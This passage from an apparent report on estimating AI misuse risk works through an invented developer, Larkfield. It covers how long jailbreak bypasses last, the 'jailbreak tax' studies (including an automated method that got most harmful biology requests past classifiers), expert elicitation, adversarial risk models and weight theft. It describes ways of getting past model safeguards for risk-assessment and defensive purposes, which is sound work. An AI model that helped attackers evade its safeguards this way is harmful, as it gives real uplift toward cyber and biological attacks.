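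Both testers worked on the same service, but one result suggests that the safeguards remove most of the uplift and the other suggests that they remove very little. If the person who finds a universal bypass publishes it, everyone else can get it in perhaps an hour instead of spending 40 hours finding one.

Repairs can force even an attacker who has found a universal bypass to search again. Suppose each universal bypass takes five days to find and the developer closes it after five days of use. The novice then spends half the time searching, so the attack takes twice as long and the uplift again falls by 75 per cent. If the developer closed each bypass after one day, the novice would spend six days to get one day of help. The model makes the work three times as fast, so the novice could do the same work without it in three days.

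A developer can fix only the bypasses it knows about. According to The Indian Express article *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, people share some methods widely online and hoard others so that companies won't close them. A public bypass takes almost no effort to use, but the developer can find it too, so a private one may work for much longer even though it helps fewer people. Larkfield should estimate how long each kind would last, because its speed at fixing public bypasses is weak evidence of how long private ones would work.

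Developers have begun to rate bypasses in a way that keeps the two costs apart. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can obtain the technique

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released the first version of a framework for rating bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards. The first criterion corresponds to the gap between the curves with and without the model. The third covers effort that an attacker may have to repeat, such as many retries, and the fourth covers the one-time effort of getting hold of the method. Such ratings help a developer decide which bypass to fix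 first, but Larkfield would still need times and probabilities for its calculation.

### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that any error overstates the risk. Larkfield's figures show how large the errors could be.

By counting only attempts that last at least two weeks, Larkfield assumes that nobody succeeds sooner. Suppose 200 people a year try for one week, and the safeguarded model gives each an extra 0.01 per cent chance of success. Together they add 0.02 expected successes a year, more than the 0.0158 from all ten longer attempts. If capability tests suggest that a week might be enough, Larkfield should lower the minimum and count these people.

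The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. But a useful model may attract people who would never have tried without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls this "volume uplift" and separates it from "efficacy uplift", an increase in each attack's chance of success. If the safeguarded model raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the expected successes would be 0.0522 and the uplift 0.0332, more than double the original estimate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped develop the calculation, says in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that it expects more people to try to evade safeguards after release. Larkfield can allow for this by using separate numbers of attempts with and without the model. It may also need separate values of f(t), because people who feel they are making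 progress may persist for longer.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters mainly because it ignores shared bypasses, which raise the average chance of success. With the earlier invented figure of a 10 per cent chance that a working bypass becomes public, and assuming that it would be available all year, the expected uplift is:

0.9 × 0.0158 + 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.0205

That is 30 per cent higher than before. It also hides the fact that the uplift is four times as high in a year with a public bypass as in one without. If the bypass appears partway through the year, the timing of attempts also matters, which a developer can explore with a simulation.

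The assumption that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes is harder to defend. An attacker might also use the model to choose a richer victim or one with better defences, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls "target uplift". Suppose a successful attack costs the victim $10 million without Larkfield's model and $20 million with it. The extra damage with safeguards is then 0.0348 × $20 million − 0.019 × $10 million, or $506,000 a year, instead of $158,000. This increase comes entirely from the higher damage per successful attack, so measuring evasion time better would not reveal it. Larkfield should estimate the damage per successful attack separately for each situation.

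Clymer and colleagues also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with the pre-mitigation model. Real attackers may instead look up the most heavily guarded answers elsewhere and use the model only for steps that resemble ordinary programming. They would then spend less time on evasion than the testers did, so the calculation would understate the risk.

They can also switch to another company's model. Timm and colleagues warn that people blocked by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another that will help them. If an equally capable rival model has safeguards that are easy to bypass, Larkfield's strong safeguards may barely reduce the total number of attacks. But Larkfield's model also adds little in that case, so the curve without it should include the help available from other companies' models.

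A case from June 2026 shows how much this comparison can matter. Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of the report. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift, however little effort it took. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could check its claim by repeating the tests.

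The last assumption is that novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. This is reasonable when most of the work happens away from the computer, because a person in a laboratory may need days to act on a few answers. It suits Larkfield less well because a model that operates software tools can carry out many steps of a network attack in an hour, so a novice with a working bypass might do weeks of work before the developer repairs it. Clymer and colleagues suggest setting the daily number to an upper limit on the requests needed for the whole attack, which for Larkfield could mean hundreds. Repairing each bypass after three requests during a test would make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

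Choosing a cautious value for every input can make the final estimate far too high. If, to be safe, Larkfield doubled both the number of attempts and the damage, its estimate of the harm with safeguards would quadruple, to about the same as its original estimate without them. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and advise particular care when a decision depends on its details. Larkfield could publish its best estimate alongside the cautious one, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from caution.

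### Harms that need only a few answers

The estimated effect of safeguards is much smaller when an attacker needs little help. Suppose a novice could get all the benefit in the table from three of the Larkfield model's answers, and each still took 2.6 hours of evasion. The total delay would be about one day, which would cut the uplift by less than 3 per cent. The same effort per request cut it by 75 per cent when novices needed help throughout the attack.

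Other defences also weaken when an attacker needs few requests or little time. Someone who makes three suspicious requests may finish before the developer bans the account, and daily repairs come too late if the attacker needs only an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that unfold this quickly as an open question. Estimates for these harms should count a single decisive answer as a breach.

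A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, either by removing it from the training data or by making the model "unlearn" it afterwards. But Clymer and colleagues point out that much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, and that researchers have found ways around current unlearning methods. Protection outside the model may matter more. More secure company networks would make attacks less likely to succeed, whether or not the attackers use AI, and good backups would reduce the damage from attacks that do succeed.

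### Whether bypassed answers are worse

A bypass might also damage the answers it produces. For instance, a model that has to work through a long, confusing request could make mistakes it would not make if someone asked plainly. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define it as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears after a bypass:

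loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80 per cent of questions correctly but 60 per cent after a bypass, the loss is 25 per cent of its normal accuracy. The calculation counts only questions that the model answers, so refusals do not affect it.

Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so Nikolić and colleagues used mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, for example by training them to decline anything on the topic. They then applied eight kinds of bypass and checked the answers. The worst bypass reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92 per cent, while others had almost no effect on accuracy. Methods that got past refusals about equally often sometimes differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy.

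In that study, Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that most methods caused similarly high losses in all three. On that evidence, a developer might have expected poor answers to provide some lasting protection.

Later results make this much less likely. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The researchers tried ten wordings of each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average loss in performance was 33.1 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, but only 7.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to reason.

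The two studies used different models and mostly different bypasses, so they don't directly contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recovering the original question from a disguised one, which helps explain why those models lost less. Both studies found methods with almost no loss, and attackers will prefer those once they know about them. The average loss over 28 bypasses is therefore less relevant to Larkfield than the smallest loss from any bypass that works against its safeguards.

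Zhu and colleagues tested an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. On the three models with Anthropic's classifiers, it got 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers, while the models' scores on science questions fell by less than 5 per cent. Making the method better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers worse. Most of the other bypasses rarely got past the classifiers.

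The loss may be larger for complicated work. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 per cent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task, the average loss was 40 per cent for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied only their own company's models and used harmless questions in place of harmful ones.

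A small loss of accuracy per answer can matter if an attack needs many correct answers in a row. If a 7.7 per cent loss applied independently to each of 20 essential answers, the chance of getting all 20 right would fall by about 80 per cent. But an attacker who could test each answer and try again would lose some time instead of failing. A manager therefore can't just lower the estimated risk by the percentage of accuracy lost in a question-and-answer test.

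Larkfield may also have already counted the loss in answer quality. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer against the pre-mitigation model's, so testers who receive poor answers have to keep working, and their extra time is included in E(r). Subtracting more for poor quality would count the same obstacle twice.

If Larkfield's testers had recorded only whether the model complied, a separate adjustment might be justified, but the evidence on long tasks is mixed. The 40 per cent loss comes from a preliminary test, while the UK institute's bypasses of GPT-5.6 reportedly supported long cyber tasks with no apparent loss. Zhu and colleagues advise against lowering an estimate of uplift without testing the specific combination of model, bypass and task. Until Larkfield has run that test, it should assume that an answer obtained through a bypass is as good as any other.

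## Using expert judgement where measurements are missing

Several of Larkfield's inputs could not have come from a test. It assumed that novices would make ten attempts a year and that one in ten would last 180 days. To interpret its clean record, it had to guess what share of weight thefts stay hidden. It also needed to know how quickly a banned attacker returns to the service, but its red team could only try legal methods, while a criminal might use someone else's identity papers.

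These inputs depend largely on what attackers want and what they manage to hide. Goldstein and Sastry note that attackers' skills, resources and intentions are hard to determine. Larkfield can't use the published forecasts of weight theft, because they cover state attackers and the whole US industry. Leaving out an input still amounts to assuming a value for it. For example, leaving out the number of attempts has the same effect as assuming one a year. Larkfield therefore has to ask experts, and using a set procedure, called structured elicitation, makes their answers easier to check.

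### Running an elicitation

Larkfield first chooses people who know different parts of the problem. Penetration testers can judge how often a campaign would succeed, investigators of extortion cases know how long criminals persist, and intelligence analysts can best judge how many groups are active. Including people who are known to disagree also helps.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a worked example. Righetti estimated how likely a person acting alone, or a group of up to five, is to cause an epidemic, and how AI might change that. He then asked six subject experts with differing views and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to review his figures. He advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts, and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

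One of Righetti's inputs was the share of people who would attempt such an attack in a given year. He split it into how many people hold beliefs that could motivate mass killing and how many of those people act on them. Surveys provide some evidence for the first part, and records of past attacks provide some for the second. He estimated about 0.3 attempts a year per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and about a tenth of that rate for science graduates. Larkfield could split its own number of attempts in a similar way, starting from the number of known extortionists.

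The experts then all receive the same evidence. Righetti's reviewers read a draft that included his own estimates, which gave them more information but may have pulled their answers towards his. Larkfield could share its test results and incident records without revealing its own estimate of 3 per cent.

Questions for experts need careful wording. Righetti's tables label a figure of about 26 per cent as the share of people without a science degree who would be "caught or otherwise stopped". His survey describes the same input as the operational success rate, which fits his totals much better. A reader who trusted the label would think that three in four of these people succeed, when he apparently meant one in four.

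Each expert answers alone, so that the most senior person's view doesn't sway the others. A range is more informative than a single number. Righetti asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile, which means the expert expects the truth to fall outside the range one time in ten. Because very small probabilities are hard to picture, he also listed rare events for comparison, from a pandemic on the scale of swine flu (about 1 in 20 each year) to being struck by lightning (about 1 in a million).

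Experts should estimate the final answer as well as the inputs. Righetti showed his reviewers what their inputs implied and then asked for an "all things considered" estimate, which could differ. He worried that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low a result, because people forget that anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones and is probably unusually capable. One reviewer found laboratory skill and avoiding capture "too intertwined" to estimate separately. In Larkfield's case, an expert might expect two campaigns a year, each with a 3 per cent chance of succeeding, which comes to about 6 per cent, and still put the yearly chance of theft at 20 per cent. Either the expert has made a mistake or the calculation leaves out a route the expert has in mind.

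The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons anonymously, and the group discusses them before each person revises in private. Righetti's reviewers disagreed about whether scientific training makes people more likely to turn to violence, or less likely because they have better careers. Averaging their numbers would have hidden that disagreement, which Larkfield might be able to settle with evidence.

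Finally, the organiser pools the answers. Righetti took the median of the reviewers' 5th percentiles, the median of their middle estimates and the median of their 95th percentiles. Without further progress in AI, the pooled chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker was 0.1 per cent a year, with a range from 0.01 to 1 per cent. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's, even after discussion had clarified why they disagreed.

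### Pooling three estimates of theft

Suppose three experts privately give Larkfield 1, 5 and 30 per cent as the chance that an organised group steals the weights within the year. These figures are invented. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by three:

(1 + 5 + 30) / 3 = 12 per cent

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(0.01 × 0.05 × 0.30)^(1/3) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 per cent

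The median is the middle answer, 5 per cent. The three methods also react very differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Method | Estimates of 1%, 5% and 30% | Highest estimate rises to 60% | Lowest estimate falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12% | 22% | 12% |
| Geometric mean | 5.3% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the three experts is right and Larkfield has no idea which. It is also the cautious choice when the expert with the highest estimate may know something the others don't, such as classified intelligence about a planned campaign. The drawback is that one expert's estimate of 30 per cent contributes ten of the mean's twelve percentage points.

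The geometric mean suits experts who have seen the same evidence and whose errors are multiplicative, so that an estimate three times too high is as likely as one three times too low. A single answer close to zero can pull the mean down too far, as the last column shows. The geometric means for theft and no theft may also not add up to 100 per cent. Here, the estimates for no theft (99, 95 and 70 per cent) have a geometric mean of 87.0 per cent, which, added to the 5.3 per cent for theft, gives only 92.3 per cent. Rescaling the two means to add up to 100 per cent raises the chance of theft to 5.8 per cent.

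The median estimate is the safest choice when an answer might be careless or self-interested, because making an extreme estimate more extreme doesn't change it. With three experts, though, the median is one person's opinion, and it would give no weight to a lone expert who had good reason to be alarmed.

Larkfield should choose its method for combining the experts' estimates before it sees them. Otherwise, if its limit for acceptable risk were 10 per cent, it could determine whether it passed by its choice of formula. It should also report the three original estimates, since "5 per cent" and "between 1 and 30 per cent" would give its board very different impressions.

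Finding out why the experts disagree may make the choice of formula matter less. Perhaps the expert who said 30 per cent suspects that a single administrator's account controls both the storage and the monitoring. Suppose all three then agree that the chance of theft is 30 per cent if such an account exists and 3 per cent if it doesn't, and that there is a 20 per cent chance it exists:

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4 per cent

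An audit can now establish whether the account exists, after which the estimate becomes either 30 or 3 per cent.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, centres on a cycle of private answers, anonymous feedback and revision. It usually gives every participant's answers equal weight. The method is fairly cheap to run and brings out people's reasons, but a narrow range of final answers may reflect participants' wish to agree more than their knowledge.

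The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For Larkfield, these might include how long intruders went unnoticed in a set of past break-ins. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. Experts get one score for accuracy, which is higher when their ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should, and another for how narrow their ranges are, so nobody can score well by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their accuracy score falls below a cut-off.

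If the experts who said 1, 5 and 30 per cent earned weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the pooled estimate would be:

0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.3 per cent

The lowest-scoring expert still contributes nearly half of the total, so a low weight reduces the influence of a high estimate less than one might expect.

Test questions are necessary because rare events provide almost no feedback on experts' estimates. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.13 to 1. It is hard, however, to find test questions that resemble the real one closely enough. An expert who knows how quickly companies fix software flaws may have no special insight into how many criminals want a model's weights.

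In the recent study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial, so their forecasts could be scored against a real result. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete biological tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Some of the models had their biological safeguards removed. About 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group finished all three main tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of the group with models, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

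| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though the tasks were close to their work. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. It is still a good reason to include people with a forecasting record in an elicitation and to score the specialists instead of assuming they are accurate.

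Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers, using a simpler method than Cooke's. Selecting the 15 most accurate people lowered the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 per cent for the whole panel to 0.18 per cent. The middle half of those 15 people still gave answers from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a more than 70-fold range.

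Three months later, 65 of the original 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Their estimates moved closer together and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of that agreement may have come from the evidence and some from forecasters following the group, but the study can't show how much came from each.

### Forecasts of biological risk with and without safeguards

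Experts have also estimated how much AI safeguards might reduce the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025). About three in five of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants then revised their forecasts under 13 assumptions about what AI could do and others about protective measures.

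| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on the VCT, a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protective measures | 0.4% |

The protective measures seem to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, because the increase over the first row shrinks from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points. This estimate is rough, since the median expert may be a different person in each row.

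Under the measures, AI companies would have to keep the weights of their leading models private and add defences against jailbreaks, and makers of synthetic DNA and similar material would have to screen customers and orders. A developer therefore can't attribute the whole drop to 0.4 per cent to its own safeguards. Each expert also had to imagine how well the jailbreak defences would hold, so the 0.4 per cent already includes some allowance for bypasses. Multiplying it by a separately measured chance of a bypass would count those defences twice.

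The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a confidence interval for each median, which shows how precisely the survey located the middle answer but not how far the experts disagreed. The later survey by Parry and colleagues, who also worked with the institute, gives a better idea of the disagreement. The middle half of their panel's estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. They don't report any questions about safeguards, so their survey can't confirm the drop to 0.4 per cent.

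Most of the earlier panel expected AI to match the virologists on the VCT only after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so in April 2025. By that panel's reasoning, the result should have raised the risk for 2028 to about 1.5 per cent. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked their panel later that year, the median estimate was still 0.3 per cent, even though they defined an outbreak slightly more broadly.

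The two panels were made up differently, which may explain the gap. The first panel may also have read too much into the VCT, since the later trial found no clear benefit from language models in an actual laboratory. Or people may change their minds less than they predict. Whatever the explanation, Larkfield should treat an answer to "what would you think if this happened?" as provisional and ask again once the event has happened.

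The trial's result may not hold for newer models. The forecasters expected language models to help novices more over time. They said a fivefold benefit in a future trial would raise their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

### When the attacker chooses

Some critics think better surveys can't fix the basic problem, because an attack is a decision rather than a random event like an earthquake. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviews more than 60 works on terrorism risk and finds that most define risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Larkfield's estimate of the expected loss from theft has the same structure.

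Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that such formulas can mislead defenders about where to spend their money. His central objection is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, adapt to defences, so a criminal who finds one route closed will look for another.

For example, using Larkfield's earlier figures, suppose a group can try only one route, with a 3 per cent chance of success through the network or a 2 per cent chance through a supplier. Larkfield's experts predict that 80 per cent of groups will choose the network, and Larkfield then improves its network security.

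| Chance of success through the network | Average chance if 80% of groups still use the network | Chance if every group picks the better route |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

With fixed shares, the improvement in the last row appears to cut the risk by more than 80 per cent. If attackers switch to the supplier, it cuts the risk by a third.

Cox also objects that the formula leaves out connections between its terms. Suppose Larkfield has a serious weakness in half of all years, and criminals learn of it. In those years they run four campaigns, each with a 6 per cent chance of success. In other years they stay away, and any campaign would fail. The averages are two campaigns a year and a 3 per cent chance of success, so the formula gives 0.06 expected thefts a year. The true figure is half of 4 × 0.06, or 0.12. A second company that always faces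 two campaigns with a 4 per cent chance each would expect 0.08. The formula would wrongly rank the second company as more exposed than Larkfield.

The US National Research Council made a related criticism in its 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, which had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices. The review recommended instead treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe a country's defences and pursue their own goals.

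Defenders of probability can answer that people can be uncertain about someone else's choice even if it isn't random. A chess player doesn't move at random, but an opponent can still think one move twice as likely as another. This seems right, so Larkfield may ask experts how many campaigns to expect. But it doesn't justify keeping their estimate fixed after Larkfield changes its defences, and Cox's objection is strongest in that case.

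Making the estimate conditional on a stated attacker means experts don't have to guess whether that attacker will try. For example, Larkfield can ask, "If a group with ten professionals and $1 million spends six months trying, how likely is it to get the weights?" This works well for comparing two security plans, provided that the imagined group can choose its own route, as a good red team would. But estimating yearly risk still requires experts to judge how many campaigns to expect each year, which is the hardest judgement.

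Cox's alternative is to model the attacker's choice. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him describing models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then uses those predictions to choose a defence. The last column of the table is a very small model of this kind. Under this model, Larkfield would work on the supplier's security once the network is the harder route.

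This is the best way to account for attackers who switch routes, but it assumes a lot about them. Real criminals may not know which route is easier, or may keep to the one they know. The defender also has to guess what they want. A group that only wants money might give up on Larkfield and rob a less careful company, which would lower Larkfield's risk without making the public much safer. The approach also still relies on experts for the 3 and 2 per cent figures.

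Using a range is a more modest remedy. If the number of campaigns could be anywhere from one every two years to six a year, and each has a 3 per cent chance of success, Larkfield's yearly chance of theft is between about 2.5 and 17 per cent, including its allowance for insiders. If Larkfield would make the same decision at both ends, it doesn't need a more precise number. Otherwise, the range shows which input needs more work. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range and no clear threshold for a decision. Widening a range also can't correct a calculation with the wrong structure. If the calculation kept the share of campaigns using each route fixed, even a wide range for the number of campaigns wouldn't account for the switch to the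 supplier.

When Larkfield elicits expert judgements, it can ask how a criminal group would respond to each defence it is considering, and have some of the experts plan as the group would. It should repeat the exercise after any major change to its security. It also has to be careful what it publishes, because a detailed estimate of which routes are weakest would help attackers.

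## Combining theft, safeguard failure and capability in one estimate

Larkfield has estimated the chance of theft and the effect of its safeguards separately, but its board wants to know how much harm the model adds overall. The simplest method is to estimate the harm attackers could add with full use of the model and multiply it by the probability that they get full use. Malcolm Murray and colleagues propose such an access factor in their December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They left it out of their own calculations because they thought determined attackers could already use most of the capabilities of leading models.

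### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. They range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state hackers who steal secrets, and they use RAND's five categories for the attackers. Each model estimates the expected loss per year in dollars:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

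The researchers estimated the chance that an attack succeeds using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. For each scenario, they mostly kept the tactics whose failure would end the attack. They estimated the chance of success at each tactic, given success at the one before, and multiplied these chances together.

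The researchers first estimated the four factors for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, mostly using figures from before criminals widely adopted it. They then estimated how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular test tasks. The tasks came from the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

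No data show how many more ransomware gangs to expect when a model solves a harder puzzle, so experts had to estimate this. Nine cybersecurity specialists each made 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

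Each model links its factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a plausible value for every factor from that expert's answers and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. With the best AI systems of late 2025, the average loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

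All nine risk models assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past a closed model's safeguards or by altering an open model. That was a reasonable simplification for determined attackers in 2025, but it is less reasonable for Larkfield's novices, because 60 per cent of their attempts last only 20 working days. Murray and colleagues expect the access factor to matter more as safeguards improve. It may already matter more for some AI models, since Timm and colleagues found no universal bypass for two of the four they tested in July 2026.

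### Why one access factor is too crude

Multiplying the whole risk by the probability of access would give zero when nobody can use the model, although some attackers succeed without it. The factor, A, should therefore apply only to the uplift:

risk = risk without the model + A × uplift with full access

Larkfield expects novices to succeed 0.019 times a year without its model, and expects full access to add 0.063 successes a year. The expected number of successes a year is therefore 0.019 + A × 0.063, where A represents access to the model. The right value of A depends on what "access" means.

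| What Larkfield might mean by access | A | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist can find a bypass | 1 | 0.063 |
| The average novice gets useful help despite the safeguards | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Someone steals the weights, or a bypass becomes public, during the year | 0.16 | 0.010 |

The last row combines the 6.8 per cent chance of theft with the earlier, invented figure of 10 per cent for a public bypass. All three rows could describe the same company in the same year, yet the highest result is six times the lowest.

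Attackers differ in how they can gain access to a model. A criminal group might steal the weights, while a novice has to get past the safeguards or wait for someone to publish a copy. Even a published copy would help some attackers more than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and adapting the largest open models takes expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

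Attackers may also have access for only part of the year. A developer can close a public bypass within days, but a stolen copy of the weights keeps working for as long as anyone wants to use it.

Attackers may also gain only some of a model's capabilities. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). The usual method is distillation, which may produce an imitation with some of the original's dangerous skills but not others. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody outside the company that developed Kimi K3 knows how much of the model's advanced ability came from distillation and how much from the developers' own work.

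A capable thief could even get more from the model than the evaluators did, in which case A would be greater than 1. Wei reports in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that about $36 of computing was enough to raise an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40 per cent. Some of the improvements require only repeated use of the model, but others require retraining it, which a thief could do.

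### Dividing the year into states

Larkfield can list the situations, or states, that novices might face and estimate how much of the year each one lasts, instead of arguing over a single value of A. All the inputs are invented.

In the first state, the safeguards hold and each novice has to spend time evading them. Their uplift is then 0.0158 successes a year.

In the second, a working bypass is public and novices can use the model almost freely. Larkfield previously allowed for a bypass that might stay public all year. It now assumes that it will find and close public bypasses, leaving them open for a total of 20 days a year, or 5.5 per cent of the time.

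In the third, novices have a stolen copy. Larkfield assumes that one theft in five leads to a copy that novices can use, because most thieves would keep the weights or sell them privately. A theft could happen at any time, so on average the copy is available for half of the year:

0.068 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0068, or 0.68 per cent of the year

| State | Share of the year | Uplift if it lasted all year | Contribution |
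|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | 93.8% | 0.0158 | 0.0148 |
| Public bypass open | 5.5% | 0.063 | 0.0035 |
| Stolen copy available to novices | 0.68% | 0.063 | 0.0004 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0187 |

Larkfield's model therefore adds about 0.0187 expected successes a year. An estimate based on the capability results alone would be 0.063, more than three times as high, and one that assumed the safeguards always hold would be 0.0158. If each success causes $10 million in damage, the expected extra damage is $187,000 a year.

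The table probably overstates the effect of short failures. The figure of 0.063 assumes that novices have unrestricted use of the model throughout an attempt. But every attempt lasts more than two weeks under the definition Larkfield took from Clymer and colleagues, and one that takes 180 working days lasts over eight months. A 20-day failure includes only about 14 working days. Most novices would have most of their work left when it ended, and some would hear about it too late.

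The size of the error depends on how the chance of success grows during an attempt. If it grew by the same amount each day, short openings would give more novices a smaller benefit each, and the average would be the same. In Larkfield's figures, however, the pre-mitigation chance grows by 0.01 percentage points a day over the first 20 days and by 0.025 points a day after day 60, so early days of free use add less if later ones don't follow. For example, if the chance grew with the square of the time spent, giving every novice free use for 5.5 per cent of an attempt would add about 30 per cent less than giving 5.5 per cent of novices free use throughout.

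But if Larkfield's model can operate software tools, a short opening might be as useful as a long one, and the table would understate the risk.

The table also covers only one year, so it understates the importance of theft. Public bypasses close, but a stolen copy remains available in later years. In the fifth year, there would be about a 5.4 per cent chance that novices already had a copy from an earlier theft. Adding the new year's 0.68 per cent brings the third state to about 6 per cent of the year, slightly more than public bypasses, though this would matter only if people still wanted to use a model that old.

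### The thief as a separate attacker

The 0.0187 figure leaves out harm by the group that steals the weights. Larkfield supposes that such a group has a one in ten chance of attempting a major network attack itself, and that the model raises the attack's chance of success by ten percentage points. The rise is modest because an organised group already has skilled people.

0.068 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00068, or about 0.0007 extra successes a year

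This is less than 4 per cent of the novices' figure, but adding the two would be misleading if the group's attacks did much more damage than the novices'. At $275 million per success, the group would account for as much expected damage as all the novices together. Larkfield should therefore convert each attacker's figure into expected damage before adding them.

### Which inputs change the answer

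Larkfield's estimate of the chance of theft ranged from 3.0 to 26.7 per cent, which looks like serious uncertainty. To find out how much this uncertainty matters, Larkfield can change one input at a time and hold the others fixed.

| Input | Invented range | Novices' uplift |
|---|---|---|
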